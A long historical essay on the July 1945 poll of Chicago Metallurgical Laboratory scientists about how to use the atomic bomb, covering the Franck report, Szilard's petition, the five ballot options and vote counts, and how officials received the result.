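# The 1945 Chicago poll on using the atomic bomb, and what it shows about surveying AI researchers

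## Why were the Chicago scientists asked about the bomb in July 1945?

In July 1945, about three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima, 150 scientists at a secret laboratory in Chicago voted on how their country should use the atomic bomb against Japan. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, ran the vote for his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. The ballot offered five options, from using the bomb in the most militarily effective way to not using it at all. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), his report to Compton, shows that the largest group, 46 percent, wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan, followed by a new chance for the Japanese to surrender. The poll is an early case of people voting on the use of a dangerous technology they had helped to build, which makes it a natural comparison for today's surveys of AI researchers. How good the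 comparison is depends partly on why the poll was held, and there is little evidence about that.

### The laboratory and the two men

The voters worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret US wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In 1939 a few scientists had warned the government that atomic energy had military uses and that the Germans were already experimenting with it. According to *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* (Morton, 1990), written for the US Army's history office, the program began that October on a very modest budget that grew to two billion dollars, and its one purpose was to produce a bomb before Germany did. By 1945 it had huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed and assembled the weapons. An Army general, Leslie Groves, ran the program.

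The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, had worked out how to run a nuclear chain reaction and use it to make plutonium. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) cites a 1943 letter from the archives in which Compton called the lab's name a "convenient blind" for this work.

Compton had won a Nobel Prize in 1927 for showing that X-rays lengthen in wavelength when they scatter, a result that grew out of his experiments with gamma rays (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). By 1945 he headed the whole Chicago side of the project, and Daniels, a chemist, directed the laboratory under him. Daniels was familiar with his staff's worries, and he became a member of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group founded that September to take up the moral and social responsibilities of scientists. The University of Chicago Library's *Guide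 to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007) lists him with the leading dissenters.

The Chicago scientists had time to argue about the bomb because they had finished most of their share of the work. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, contrasts them with the scientists at Los Alamos, who were racing to assemble the weapons and seldom asked whether they should go on. Richard Feynman, who worked there, said near the end of his life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. At Chicago's Met Lab, scientists and engineers had begun to discuss how nuclear energy would affect the postwar world. John Simpson, one of the younger physicists, recalled that his generation discussed the question from 1944 onward without knowing that senior colleagues were already discussing it in depth, because security rules kept the two groups apart.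 The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organized seminars anyway.

### From Germany's surrender to the Scientific Panel's reply

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, which for many in Chicago removed the reason for building the bomb. The people running the project had already decided to go ahead even if Germany was defeated. Byers quotes Groves's note of a conversation on 27 March with the Under Secretary of War, who asked whether anyone was flinching from using the weapon. Groves answered that he had heard no such rumors, and the two agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead.

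In early May the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science administrators, to advise on the use and postwar control of the bomb. Its members included James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, and Karl Compton. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Karl's brother Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer.

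At the committee's meeting of 31 May, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested that demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese might persuade them to surrender. Others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or bring American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise. The committee dropped the idea and on 1 June recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a military target surrounded by other buildings. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy, later dissented from the decision to give no warning. Stimson took the recommendation to President Truman on 6 June.

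Compton briefed the Met Lab on 2 June, but accounts differ on what he told his staff. According to the Department of Energy, he told them the Interim Committee's conclusions. Byers thinks he told the senior people that the committee existed but not that it would advise immediate use of the bomb. She doubts that he was unaware of this himself, because his brother Karl was on the committee. Either way, the laboratory decided to produce a second opinion.

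James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, chaired the group of seven that wrote *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that other countries would have the bomb within a few years whatever the United States did to keep its secrets, so only an international agreement to control it could make anyone safe, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for that agreement. They proposed exploding the first bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, and using the bomb on Japan afterward only if those nations and the American public approved. They added that if control was hopeless, the United States had even more reason to wait, because early use would start the arms race sooner and cut into its lead.

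Compton sent the Franck report to Washington on 12 June with a cover memo. He objected that holding back the bomb would prolong the war and lead to more deaths, and that without a "military demonstration" the world might never accept the sacrifices that lasting security required. Kirstein complains that Compton did not mention the conditions under which Franck's group would have accepted an attack, and Byers thinks he meant to weaken the report's effect. Both have a point, but in Compton's favor, he forwarded the report the day after it was dated.

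The Scientific Panel's four members answered on 16 June that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Oppenheimer later said that they had mainly weighed saving lives in the war and the effect on the stability of the postwar world. He also said that they "didn't know beans about the military situation." The Interim Committee agreed with the Panel on 21 June.

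This left Compton in an odd position, because he headed the project where the dissent arose and forwarded the dissenters' papers to Washington with his comments, but was also one of the four advisers who had told the government not to follow the dissenters' recommendations.

### Szilard's petition and the replies to it

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at the Met Lab, had helped start the bomb project by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In the spring of 1945 he tried to reach Roosevelt again, with another letter of introduction from Einstein, but Roosevelt died on 12 April without opening it. Szilard then met Byrnes, and later recalled that Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. Szilard also served on Franck's committee, and in July he drafted a petition.

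In the 3 July version of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) granted that destroying Japanese cities with atomic bombs might be effective warfare, but argued that it could not be justified in the current circumstances, at least not unless the United States first announced its terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. He sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he conceded that the chance of changing anything might be small, but thought it important that a large number of scientists go on record against the bomb on moral grounds. The petition got nowhere at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures there, but he told an interviewer quoted by the Nuclear Museum that Oppenheimer talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of having given in.

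Scientists at Oak Ridge were more active. Eighteen of them backed Szilard's petition on 13 July but replaced its last paragraph with a demand that Japan first receive convincing warnings of a new weapon. Kirstein counts 87 names across the Oak Ridge petitions. A small group around the chemist George Parker opposed them. On 16 July Parker wrote to Compton in favor of immediate use without warning, partly because he thought an impressive victory would help tame the Russians. He and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, also issued a "counterpetition" in which they accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for people with sons and daughters at the front.

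By then Szilard had softened his text. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 others at the Met Lab asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers ranged from the physicist Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology division to junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. They signed nine separate copies, which is probably one reason historians give different totals. Szilard said 67 at the time. He later recalled that the first version had drawn about 53 signatures, so the milder wording added some signers, but not many.

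Accounts differ on how much the petition's wording changed, which bears on the poll. On 24 July Compton wrote to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's principal deputies, that Szilard had first sought signatures against any use of the bomb in this war, and had failed. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton likewise wrote that the other scientists refused to sign and that Szilard had to rewrite the petition to approve of use after a warning. Kirstein calls this a myth, since both versions allowed for use if Japan rejected the terms. He is right that the first version left open the possibility of use, but he goes a little far in treating the two as nearly the same. Under the first version, a Japanese refusal would only have called for a re-examination of the American position, while signers of the second accepted that the country might be forced to use the bomb.

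### Whose idea was the poll?

Compton ordered the poll. Daniels opened his memo on the results by saying he had followed "the suggestion of your letter, AC-2757." He had taken excerpts from that letter, containing the questions, to the section chiefs. Morton also writes that the poll took place at Compton's request.

Greg Mitchell, a journalist who has written several books on the subject, writes in both *The First Nuclear Protest* (2021) and *On July 4, 1945* (2025) that Groves commissioned the poll. The two accounts are compatible, because Daniels's memo would read the same if Groves had asked Compton for a poll and Compton had then written to Daniels. Groves certainly wanted to know more about Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's science adviser and once Szilard's employer at Oxford, asking what Szilard had talked about when the two met in 1943. In this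 exchange, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves complained that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security, and Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been good "to the point of brusqueness." Groves may have commissioned the poll, but this is unproven. Collecting material against one scientist does not show that he ordered a poll of 150 others, and nothing in Daniels's memo connects him with it.

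Daniels did not record why Compton wanted the vote either, so we have to infer the motive from the circumstances, and some of the published dates are unreliable. Morton places both the poll and the petition before the Scientific Panel's reply of 16 June, as if the Panel had considered them, but both date from July. The exact date of the ballot is uncertain. Daniels gave it as "Thursday afternoon, July 18," but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. If he had the weekday right and the vote took place on Thursday 12 July, it came before the Oak Ridge petition, Parker's letter and Szilard's final text. The poll would then have been a response to Szilard's first draft, which had been circulating for nine days, rather than to an exchange of petitions and counter-petitions.

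Whichever date is correct, the most likely motive is that Compton, or someone above him, wanted to know how widely the laboratory shared Szilard's views. A ballot with several options shows how many people would rather see the bomb used at once, or would want something between that and Szilard's position, whereas a petition counts only the people who agree with it. Compton's memo of 24 July also suggests this motive, because in it he told Groves's deputy how little support Szilard had found for a ban.

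Compton may also have wanted the answers as advice. The questions were about what to do with the bomb, not about Szilard, and as a member of the Scientific Panel he was well placed to pass the answers on. But the Panel and the Interim Committee had both given their recommendations weeks before, so informing the decision is unlikely to have been the main purpose. Kirstein, who judges Compton's conduct that summer more harshly, thinks that Compton and others who claimed that the laboratory favored the bomb were trying to quell opposition to its immediate use. That reading fits the cover memo of 12 June better than it fits the poll. Someone who only wanted to quell opposition had little reason to let 150 people put their choices in envelopes, with two of the five options ruling out any military use of the bomb.

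## What were the five options, and how did the scientists vote?

All the voting took place in a single afternoon. Compton's letter contained the questions, and Daniels carried excerpts from it, marked "Secret," to the laboratory's eight section chiefs. He asked the chiefs to show the questions individually to "some of the members of their group." Each person read the options, chose the one closest to his view, and put its number in an envelope. The ballots went back to Daniels for counting, and the chiefs returned every copy of the questions to be destroyed.

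This was a sensible way to poll people about a secret weapon, because voters kept no copy of the options and didn't have to state their views in front of colleagues. But it left little time to discuss the options, and a voter who was unsure what one of them meant could only ask a section chief, who had probably seen no more than the same excerpt.

Daniels left out the Patent Division and the Argonne Laboratory, where the Met Lab ran experimental reactors outside the city. He estimated that about two thirds of the remaining "academic personnel" voted.

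### The date

The weekday and the date in Daniels's memo do not match, so one of them must be wrong. The most likely date is Thursday 12 July, which other accounts give. Someone writing up a vote soon afterward is more likely to get the weekday right than the date, and whoever transcribed the memo may have misread a 2 as an 8. Thursday 19 July is also possible, but the bookseller J. F. Ptak, who has written about the poll on his blog, places it before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, on 16 July.

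If the 12 July date is right, nobody who voted knew that the bomb worked. Most physicists on the project expected it to, and some in Chicago could tell that a test was coming. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Howard Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, says that Szilard guessed this when Chicago could no longer telephone Los Alamos. Still, the voters who wanted a demonstration were proposing to show the enemy a device that nobody had ever set off. A week later, after the test, a demonstration on American soil would have been less risky, but dropping a bomb from an airplane over Japan would still have been untried.

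### The ballot and the count

Daniels reported 150 votes, divided as follows.

| Option | What it proposed | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender" at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2 | Give "a military demonstration in Japan," then a renewed opportunity to surrender before "full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
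| 3 | Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4 | Withhold military use, but show the public in an experiment what the weapons can do | 16 | 11% |
| 5 | Keep all work on the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only option 1 included a reason to choose it: a quick surrender with few American deaths. The other four described just a procedure. If that wording influenced anyone, it probably drew them toward option 1, so its 15 percent seems more likely to overestimate support for immediate use than to underestimate it. No option mentioned Japanese lives. The version in Atomic Archive's *Chicago Questionnaire* has the same five choices and votes but slightly different wording, with "bombs" for "weapon" and a human cost "to U.S." instead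 of to the armed forces.

### Three totals from one table

People have drawn quite different conclusions from these numbers. Options 1, 2 and 3 all allowed eventual full use of the bomb, and 131 people, or 87 percent, chose one of them. Options 2, 3 and 4 all began with some kind of demonstration, and they got 124 votes, or 83 percent. Only options 2 and 3 combined the two, with a demonstration first and full use if Japan kept fighting. They got 108 votes, or 72 percent.

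Ptak gives the first and last of these totals and complains that people have stretched the results to fit their needs. His own statement that the 87 percent "favored some sort of military use" is a little strong. Someone who chose option 3 may have hoped that a test in front of Japanese observers would end the war, and accepted full use only as a last resort.

Morton's 1957 history for the U.S. Army reports that about two thirds of the voters wanted a preliminary demonstration, and that the rest split between all-out use and no use at all. He must have added options 2 and 3, which together received 72 percent, closer to three quarters. His count groups the 16 people who chose option 4 with those who wanted no use. They did oppose using the bomb on Japan, but they also wanted a demonstration.

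Compton reprinted the poll in his 1956 memoir. When Washington asked what he thought, he answered, in words Ptak quotes, that his vote was "with the majority" and that the bomb should be used, "but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender." No single option had a majority, so he was either adding options together or using the word loosely for the 46 percent. Either way, he took the vote as support for using the bomb with some restraint.

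Of the three totals, 72 percent describes the voters best. The 87 percent figure combines people who would have bombed Japan at once with people who first wanted to invite the Japanese to watch a test. The 83 percent figure includes 16 people who did not want to use the bomb as a weapon at all. Both figures are accurate, so a defender of the bombing can quote 87 percent and a critic 83 percent without misreporting the poll's numbers.

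### The people who did not vote

If 150 votes were about two thirds of the eligible staff, then about 225 people were eligible and about 75 did not vote. If those 75 held different views from the people who voted, their absence could have distorted the result, which survey researchers call non-response bias. Nobody can now ask them what they thought, but it is possible to calculate how much their votes could have changed the result.

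If all 75 non-voters had chosen option 1, it would have had 98 of 225 votes, or 44 percent. It would have overtaken option 2 as the most popular choice, but most of the staff would still have chosen something else. Such a unanimous choice is very unlikely, since only 15 percent of the actual voters chose option 1. Even if none of the 75 had chosen option 2, option 1 would have needed at least 46 of their votes to tie.

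In a later post, Ptak gives a larger number of eligible people, writing that Daniels asked 250 scientists and 150 responded. The technology site Gizmodo repeated the figure of 250 when it invited readers to take the same poll 65 years later. With 100 missing votes instead of 75, option 1 could have reached 49 percent. The table below gives the lowest and highest share each position could have had if everyone eligible had voted.

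| Position | Among the 150 voters | If 225 were eligible | If 250 were eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate use (option 1) | 15% | 10–44% | 9–49% |
| Military demonstration in Japan (option 2) | 46% | 31–64% | 28–68% |
| Demonstration first, then full use if needed (options 2 and 3) | 72% | 48–81% | 43–83% |
| Any demonstration first (options 2 to 4) | 83% | 55–88% | 50–90% |
| Full use at some point (options 1 to 3) | 87% | 58–92% | 52–92% |

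So whether 225 or 250 people were eligible, option 1 would not have had a majority however the missing people had voted, and the options that left room for eventual full use would have. Some kind of demonstration first would also have had a certain majority if 225 people were eligible. If 250 were, it might have fallen just short, because its 124 votes are just under half of 250.

The figure of 250 is the less reliable of the two. Daniels did not give it, and 150 out of 250 is 60 percent, somewhat less than his two thirds. The claim that 250 people received the ballot and 100 did not answer also fits badly with his description. He asked the chiefs to approach only some of their people, and he wrote that each person polled put a number in an envelope. Most of the third who did not vote had probably never seen the questions.

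This makes the section chiefs' choices more important than any reluctance to vote. A chief might have picked senior people, those he trusted to be discreet, or whoever was in the building that Thursday. Daniels did not record how the chiefs chose or how each section voted. The ranges in the table hold whatever the reason for a missing vote, but because the chiefs did not choose at random, we can't calculate an ordinary margin of error to say where within a range the truth probably lies. The chiefs may not all have leaned the same way. The director of the biology division, who may well have been one of them, signed Szilard's petition a few days later.

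The ranges also don't cover anyone outside the eligible group. The poll left out Argonne, where at least one physicist, David Hill, signed the petition. Limiting the vote to "academic personnel" may have excluded others. The petition's signers included a technician and two soldiers from the Army's technical detachment, and it is unclear whether Daniels would have counted them. Gizmodo accurately describes the voters as scientists "working on the Manhattan Project", but readers might wrongly assume that scientists at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge were also asked these questions.

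### What did "military demonstration" mean?

The wording of option 2, the most popular choice, is a bigger problem than the missing votes. The ballot did not define a "military demonstration in Japan." The phrase could have meant exploding a bomb over an empty part of the country or just offshore, destroying a naval base, or destroying a city and then pausing. Using an empty site would have been close to option 3, but with a different location and a larger audience, while destroying a city would have differed from option 1 mainly in the pause afterward.

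Compton wrote the questions, and he had used the same phrase to mean an attack a month earlier, in his cover memo to the Franck report. Later historians have used it this way too. In Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it refers to the course the Scientific Panel preferred to a technical test. The kind of target the Interim Committee had recommended was in practice part of a city. The people who picked the targets also wanted the first attack to be spectacular enough for other countries to grasp how important the weapon was, so they saw bombing a city as a demonstration.

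The voters had less reason to read the phrase that way. Few of them had probably seen Compton's memo, while Franck's committee, which had proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place, had worked in their own laboratory. Option 2 was also next to option 1 on the ballot and included a chance to surrender before "full use," so a reader would naturally take it to mean something milder than the most effective attack available. Morton, in the U.S. Army history, understood the two kinds of demonstration as one "on a military objective" and one in an uninhabited place, which suggests he pictured option 2 as a strike on something like a base.

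Papers Past's *Scientists Horrified*, a newspaper item from September 1945, reports the views of Samuel Allison, a physicist who had helped direct the Trinity test and who spoke for 17 atomic scientists. Allison said he had hoped that the United States could shorten the war merely by showing that it had the bomb, for example by dropping one on an unoccupied island or in Japanese home waters. Dropping one in Japanese waters would have been a military demonstration in Japan with few or no deaths. But Allison was speaking after Hiroshima, when people had reason to remember their hopes as gentler than they had been, and the item does not connect him with the poll.

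Most of those who chose option 2 were probably thinking of something well short of destroying a city. But Daniels collected only numbers, so the ballots cannot confirm this, and voters may have had different targets in mind.

Which view had a majority depends on what the 69 people who chose option 2 meant. If they all meant a harmless explosion, 124 people, or 83 percent, wanted the first bomb to kill nobody, and only 23 wanted to begin with an attack. If they all meant an attack on a base or a city, 92 people, or 61 percent, were willing to begin by killing people, and only 55, or 37 percent, wanted a harmless demonstration first. On the loosest reading, option 2 comes close to describing even what happened in August. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, Japan had three days to surrender, and then the second bomb fell on Nagasaki. The wording allows that reading, though hardly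 anyone who chose option 2 in the hope of sparing cities would have accepted it.

### Choices the ballot left out

The ballot left out some positions that people in the laboratory held. Szilard's petition, for example, called for published surrender terms, not a demonstration. A voter who agreed with him had to choose either a demonstration, which the petition had not requested, or not using the bomb at all. This makes the petition and the poll hard to compare, even though many of the same people probably took part in both. But they do not contradict each other, since only 19 voters chose an option that ruled out military use, and Szilard's final text did not rule it out either.

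Supporters of the Franck report had a similar difficulty. Option 3 included a demonstration, but to a Japanese audience and without the international and public approval that the report required before any attack. Option 4 included a public demonstration but did not allow later use under any conditions. Two people who agreed with the report could reasonably have voted differently, so the split between the 39 votes for option 3 and the 16 for option 4 may overstate how much those voters disagreed.

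The scientists also could not vote for a written warning alone, for waiting, or for "don't know." Each gave one number, with no second choice and no reasons.

### What the voters were not told

The voters had to judge how to end a war they knew little about beyond what was in the newspapers. The options, as Daniels copied them, included no information about the military situation. Morton's U.S. Army history describes what officials in Washington and the Pacific were discussing that summer. The military planned to invade Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November and to land near the center of the country five months later. Admirals Leahy and King thought that a blockade and bombing could defeat Japan without an invasion. General MacArthur replied that nobody had proved that bombing alone would work. Groves expected to have only two bombs by August and estimated that it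 would take two to end the war, so a demonstration would have used half the supply. A third bomb would have been ready later that month, so the shortage would have lasted only a week or two.

Any of these facts could have changed votes. A scientist who thought the only alternative to the bomb was a bloody invasion had a strong reason to choose option 1. One who had heard that senior admirals considered Japan beaten might have moved toward options 3 or 4, and one who knew about the two bombs might have hesitated to use the first on an empty beach.

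The voters knew no more about the diplomacy. According to Atomic Archive, Stimson had outlined to Truman on 2 July the peace terms for Japan, which included demilitarization and the prosecution of war criminals. Options 2 and 3 both offered Japan another opportunity to surrender, but the value of that opportunity depended on the terms, which the voters had no way of knowing. The four physicists on the Scientific Panel had much better access to Washington, but they had little military information either, as Oppenheimer later admitted. They had at least been able to discuss the question among themselves before answering it. Most of the voters probably did not know that the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning.

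## Who saw the result, and did it affect the decision?

The poll's result went from Daniels to Compton, then to Colonel Nichols and General Groves, and reached the office of Secretary of War Stimson on 1 August 1945, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Compton and Nichols certainly read it, and both took it as support for using the bomb. There is no sign that Stimson read it, and Truman almost certainly did not.

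### From Chicago to Washington

If the scientists voted on 12 July, the result stayed in Chicago for twelve days. Compton may have been waiting to send several papers together. Szilard reluctantly agreed to use official channels and gave him the petition on 19 July. Kirstein describes six unsigned copies and a signed one in a separate envelope, which Szilard wanted only the people who handled the President's mail to open. Nichols had also passed Compton the papers from Oak Ridge, hoping for a summary, but Compton wrote only about the ones from Chicago.

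Compton answered Washington on 23 July that his vote was "with the majority", but the source of this quotation is uncertain. In a 2008 post for JF Ptak Science Books, Ptak credits it to the version of Morton's history published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1957, but the account of the poll in the Army's reprint of Morton does not include it. It more likely comes from Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest*, in which case he was recalling his own words eleven years later. He probably meant that he agreed with the largest group, who wanted a military demonstration. He had used "military demonstration" in June to mean an attack, so he could say this without contradicting his advice as a member of the Scientific Panel.

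The next day Compton sent Nichols the letter, quoted by Kirstein, in which he claimed that Szilard had first wanted "no use of the new weapons in this war." Nichols cited the poll's percentages a day later, so Compton had presumably sent them with this letter or shortly before it.

Nichols forwarded the papers to Groves on 25 July, by military police courier. His covering letter, which Gest quotes from the National Archives, is the best evidence of how the Army interpreted the poll. Nichols recommended sending everything to the President "with the proper comments," because this would make it easier to control scientists who had political ideas about the bomb. He assured Groves that, whatever Szilard had hoped, the papers "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon," citing the 15 percent who wanted the most effective military use and the 46 percent who wanted a military demonstration.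 In the passage Gest quotes, Nichols did not mention the other 58 voters, 39 percent of the total, who wanted a test in front of Japanese observers or no military use at all.

Groves kept the papers for about a week. According to Kirstein, he sent them on once Stimson had returned from the Potsdam Conference, the Allied summit in Germany. Gest contradicts himself, writing in one passage that Stimson was still in Europe when the papers arrived and in a later one that he had come back on 30 July. The later passage is more likely to be right, because the official who explained why the papers went no further mentioned only the President's absence.

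This official was R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary. In a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces, Arneson gave two main reasons for not sending the papers to the White House: the "proper authorities" had already settled the question, and the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. He added that Truman was out of the country. He wrote only that "it was decided," so it is unclear whether Stimson had any part in the decision. According to Gest, Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put the papers in the secret file. Somebody had looked at the petition, since Gest found the envelope addressed to the President roughly torn open, with no receipt markings.

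Gest also writes that Stimson alluded to the poll in his 1947 article defending the bombing, which would mean he eventually heard of it. But the passage Gest quotes, on divided scientific opinion, comes from the Scientific Panel's report of 16 June, almost a month before the vote.

### Did the poll come too late?

The dates make it hard to see how the poll could have changed much.

| Date in 1945 | The poll | The decision |
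|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | The Interim Committee recommends using the bomb without warning |
| 16 June | | The Scientific Panel sees no acceptable alternative to military use |
| 21 June | | The Interim Committee reaffirms its recommendation |
| 12 July (probably) | The scientists vote | |
| 24 July | Compton writes to Nichols | |
| 25 July | Nichols writes to Groves | Date of the strike order |
| 1 August | The papers reach Stimson's office | |
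| 6 August | | The United States bombs Hiroshima |

Groves drafted the strike order, and Truman and Stimson approved it at Potsdam. The order has the same date as Nichols's letter, so Groves had probably finished it before he saw the poll. The introduction to *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945) points out that the targets were the cities themselves, and that the military could drop more bombs as soon as the project had them ready.

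If the vote took place on 12 July, the longest delay was in Chicago, where the result stayed for twelve of the 25 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Nichols then had it for one day, Groves for seven and Stimson's office for five. If the vote took place on 19 July, Compton had the result in Chicago for only five days.

The poll clearly came too late to influence the Interim Committee. Whether it was too late to influence Truman depends on whether he still had a decision to make, and historians disagree about that. Burr (2005) summarizes the dispute in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of documents from the National Security Archive. Martin Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz have argued that Truman made "a real decision" among different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb,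 and Robert Norris thinks he merely decided not to override existing plans. In a report prepared for Truman's briefing in April, Groves wrote that the target had always been Japan, which supports Bernstein and Norris.

If Bernstein is right, even a poll in May would have made no difference. He wrote of the petition that it "could not halt the momentum of the Manhattan Project," and Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, came to agree with him. Sherwin's view implies that Truman could have considered the poll at any time before he approved the strike order, and in principle could have withdrawn the order afterward. Reaching him in Germany would not have been hard. Harrison cabled Stimson at Potsdam on 17 July with news of the Trinity test, and Groves followed with a detailed report. Someone could have sent the poll's five numbers the same way.

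### Did Groves suppress it?

Mitchell writes that Groves squelched the poll, and that more than 80 percent of the voters wanted only a demonstration. The percentage is misleading because most of those voters accepted full use of the bomb if a demonstration failed. But there is some support for the claim that Groves squelched the poll. Nichols advised him to send the papers to the President, but Groves sent them to Stimson's office instead, after a week's delay when every day mattered. He had also spent part of that month looking for evidence against Szilard.

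Groves still treated the petition as a threat after the war. When Szilard tried to publish it in August 1945, Groves had it reclassified as secret. In a letter stamped "Secret," an officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude that dissension had slowed the project. Kirstein describes a later Army list that sorted the signers into "important" and "not important," but he found no evidence of a purge.

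But all of this concerns the petition. The poll named nobody, and Nichols had told Groves that it helped the Army's case. If Groves believed him, he had little reason to hide the poll. He may have held the papers back because of Szilard, and delayed the poll only because it was in the same package. Or he may just have been waiting for Stimson to get home. The papers were delivered two days after Stimson returned, which would fit that explanation well.

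### Had officials already considered a demonstration?

Morton writes that by mid-June officials had "considered and rejected" the opponents' arguments. He misdated the poll, but he was right that officials had discussed a demonstration. It is less clear how seriously they took it. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow wrote that he remembered Ernest Lawrence saying he had favored a demonstration and that the Scientific Panel had debated it for about an hour. Lawrence wrote back that it had been more like ten minutes.

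On 26 June Harrison sent Stimson a summary of the Franck report. Kirstein complains that Harrison described the report as rejecting any use of the bomb at that time, although it set out conditions for using it. Alice Kimball Smith, a historian and former editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubted that Stimson ever gave the report his "careful and personal attention."

The evidence that Truman considered a demonstration is weaker still. Gest quotes a 1991 memoir by Truman's adviser Clark Clifford, who recalled Truman saying he had thought about a demonstration and concluded that it would not be enough. But Clifford also wrote that nobody had presented Truman with a full argument for one. Smith believed that Ralph Bard, the Interim Committee member who wanted to warn Japan, had made his case to Truman in person. According to Burr, Bernstein notes that Bard later denied this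 and that the White House appointment logs support Bard's denial.

Officials had therefore at least briefly considered the idea that most of the voters favored, and rejected it. There is no evidence that any of them reconsidered it because of the vote.

### Did the vote support the Army's plans?

Nichols still thought so in his 1987 memoir, where he gave the "bottom line" of the poll as 61 percent in favor of using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. He got this figure by adding options 1 and 2, so it is correct only if everyone who chose a military demonstration meant an attack. An Army officer in July 1945 could easily have read the phrase that way.

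Even on that reading, the vote did not support "the present plans." Option 2 included a renewed chance to surrender before full use of the weapon, and the strike order included no such pause. Nichols almost certainly noticed this, because he copied the whole option into his letter. Only the 23 people who chose option 1 voted for something close to what the Army planned.

Kirstein is more sympathetic to Nichols's view of the papers as a whole. He argues that the scientists "only modestly questioned" the decision, and that Compton and Nichols described the final petition more accurately than Szilard did. He is right that most of the scientists accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb. But the poll was about how to use it, and on that most of the voters disagreed with the plan.

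The claim that the government ignored the poll is therefore true of Truman and probably of Stimson, but not of Nichols, who read the result and used it to reassure his superior. The poll's lateness and Nichols's misreading of it are better explanations for its lack of effect than suppression is.

### Should the scientists' votes have counted?

Some defenders of the decision think that Washington had no reason to pay attention to the Chicago scientists. Newman (2003), in *Moral Judgments and Wars of the Twentieth Century*, starts from Smith's distinction between the scientists close to the decision, who concentrated on ending the war, and those in Chicago, who took the long view. Newman accepts the distinction but finds it arrogant of the Chicago scientists to assume that their distance from the decision gave them better judgment. His main example is Szilard's claim, in the letter he took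 to Byrnes, that only the scientists working on the bomb could assess the situation the country would soon face.

Newman also attacks the Franck report as incoherent because it warned of unprecedented destruction but doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will. This is a little unfair, since Franck's group was comparing the first, inefficient bombs with the much larger stockpile they expected within years. But they did underestimate the first bombs, which is awkward because their claim to be heard rested on their technical knowledge.

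Officials also had information that the scientists in Chicago lacked. Burr includes summaries of decoded Japanese cables from the week of the vote, which show that Tokyo was asking the Soviet Union to help end the war but rejecting unconditional surrender. Historians still argue over whether this meant that Japan was close to giving up.

These are good reasons for leaving the decision to the President, but weaker ones for keeping the result from him, since he could have read it in a minute and disregarded it. Arneson's point that the scientists had already spoken through the Scientific Panel is not convincing either. The Panel had reported almost four weeks before the vote, and 72 percent of the voters wanted a demonstration followed by another chance for Japan to surrender, which the government was not planning to offer.

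A better justification for not showing Truman the poll is that it contained no arguments. The scientists knew more than he did about how quickly other countries could build a bomb and how powerful later bombs would be, but the vote count conveyed none of this. The Franck report covered both subjects, and Stimson's office had received it in June.

### Publication

Compton and Daniels published the result in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948, as "A Poll of Scientists at Chicago, July 1945." According to Kirstein, they told readers that the documents "were transmitted to the White House." Arneson's memorandum shows that this was false, though they may well have believed it. Compton included the poll in *Atomic Quest* in 1956, and the *Bulletin* reprinted it in October 1958. Ptak's page number for this reprint falls within Smith's long article on the Chicago scientists.

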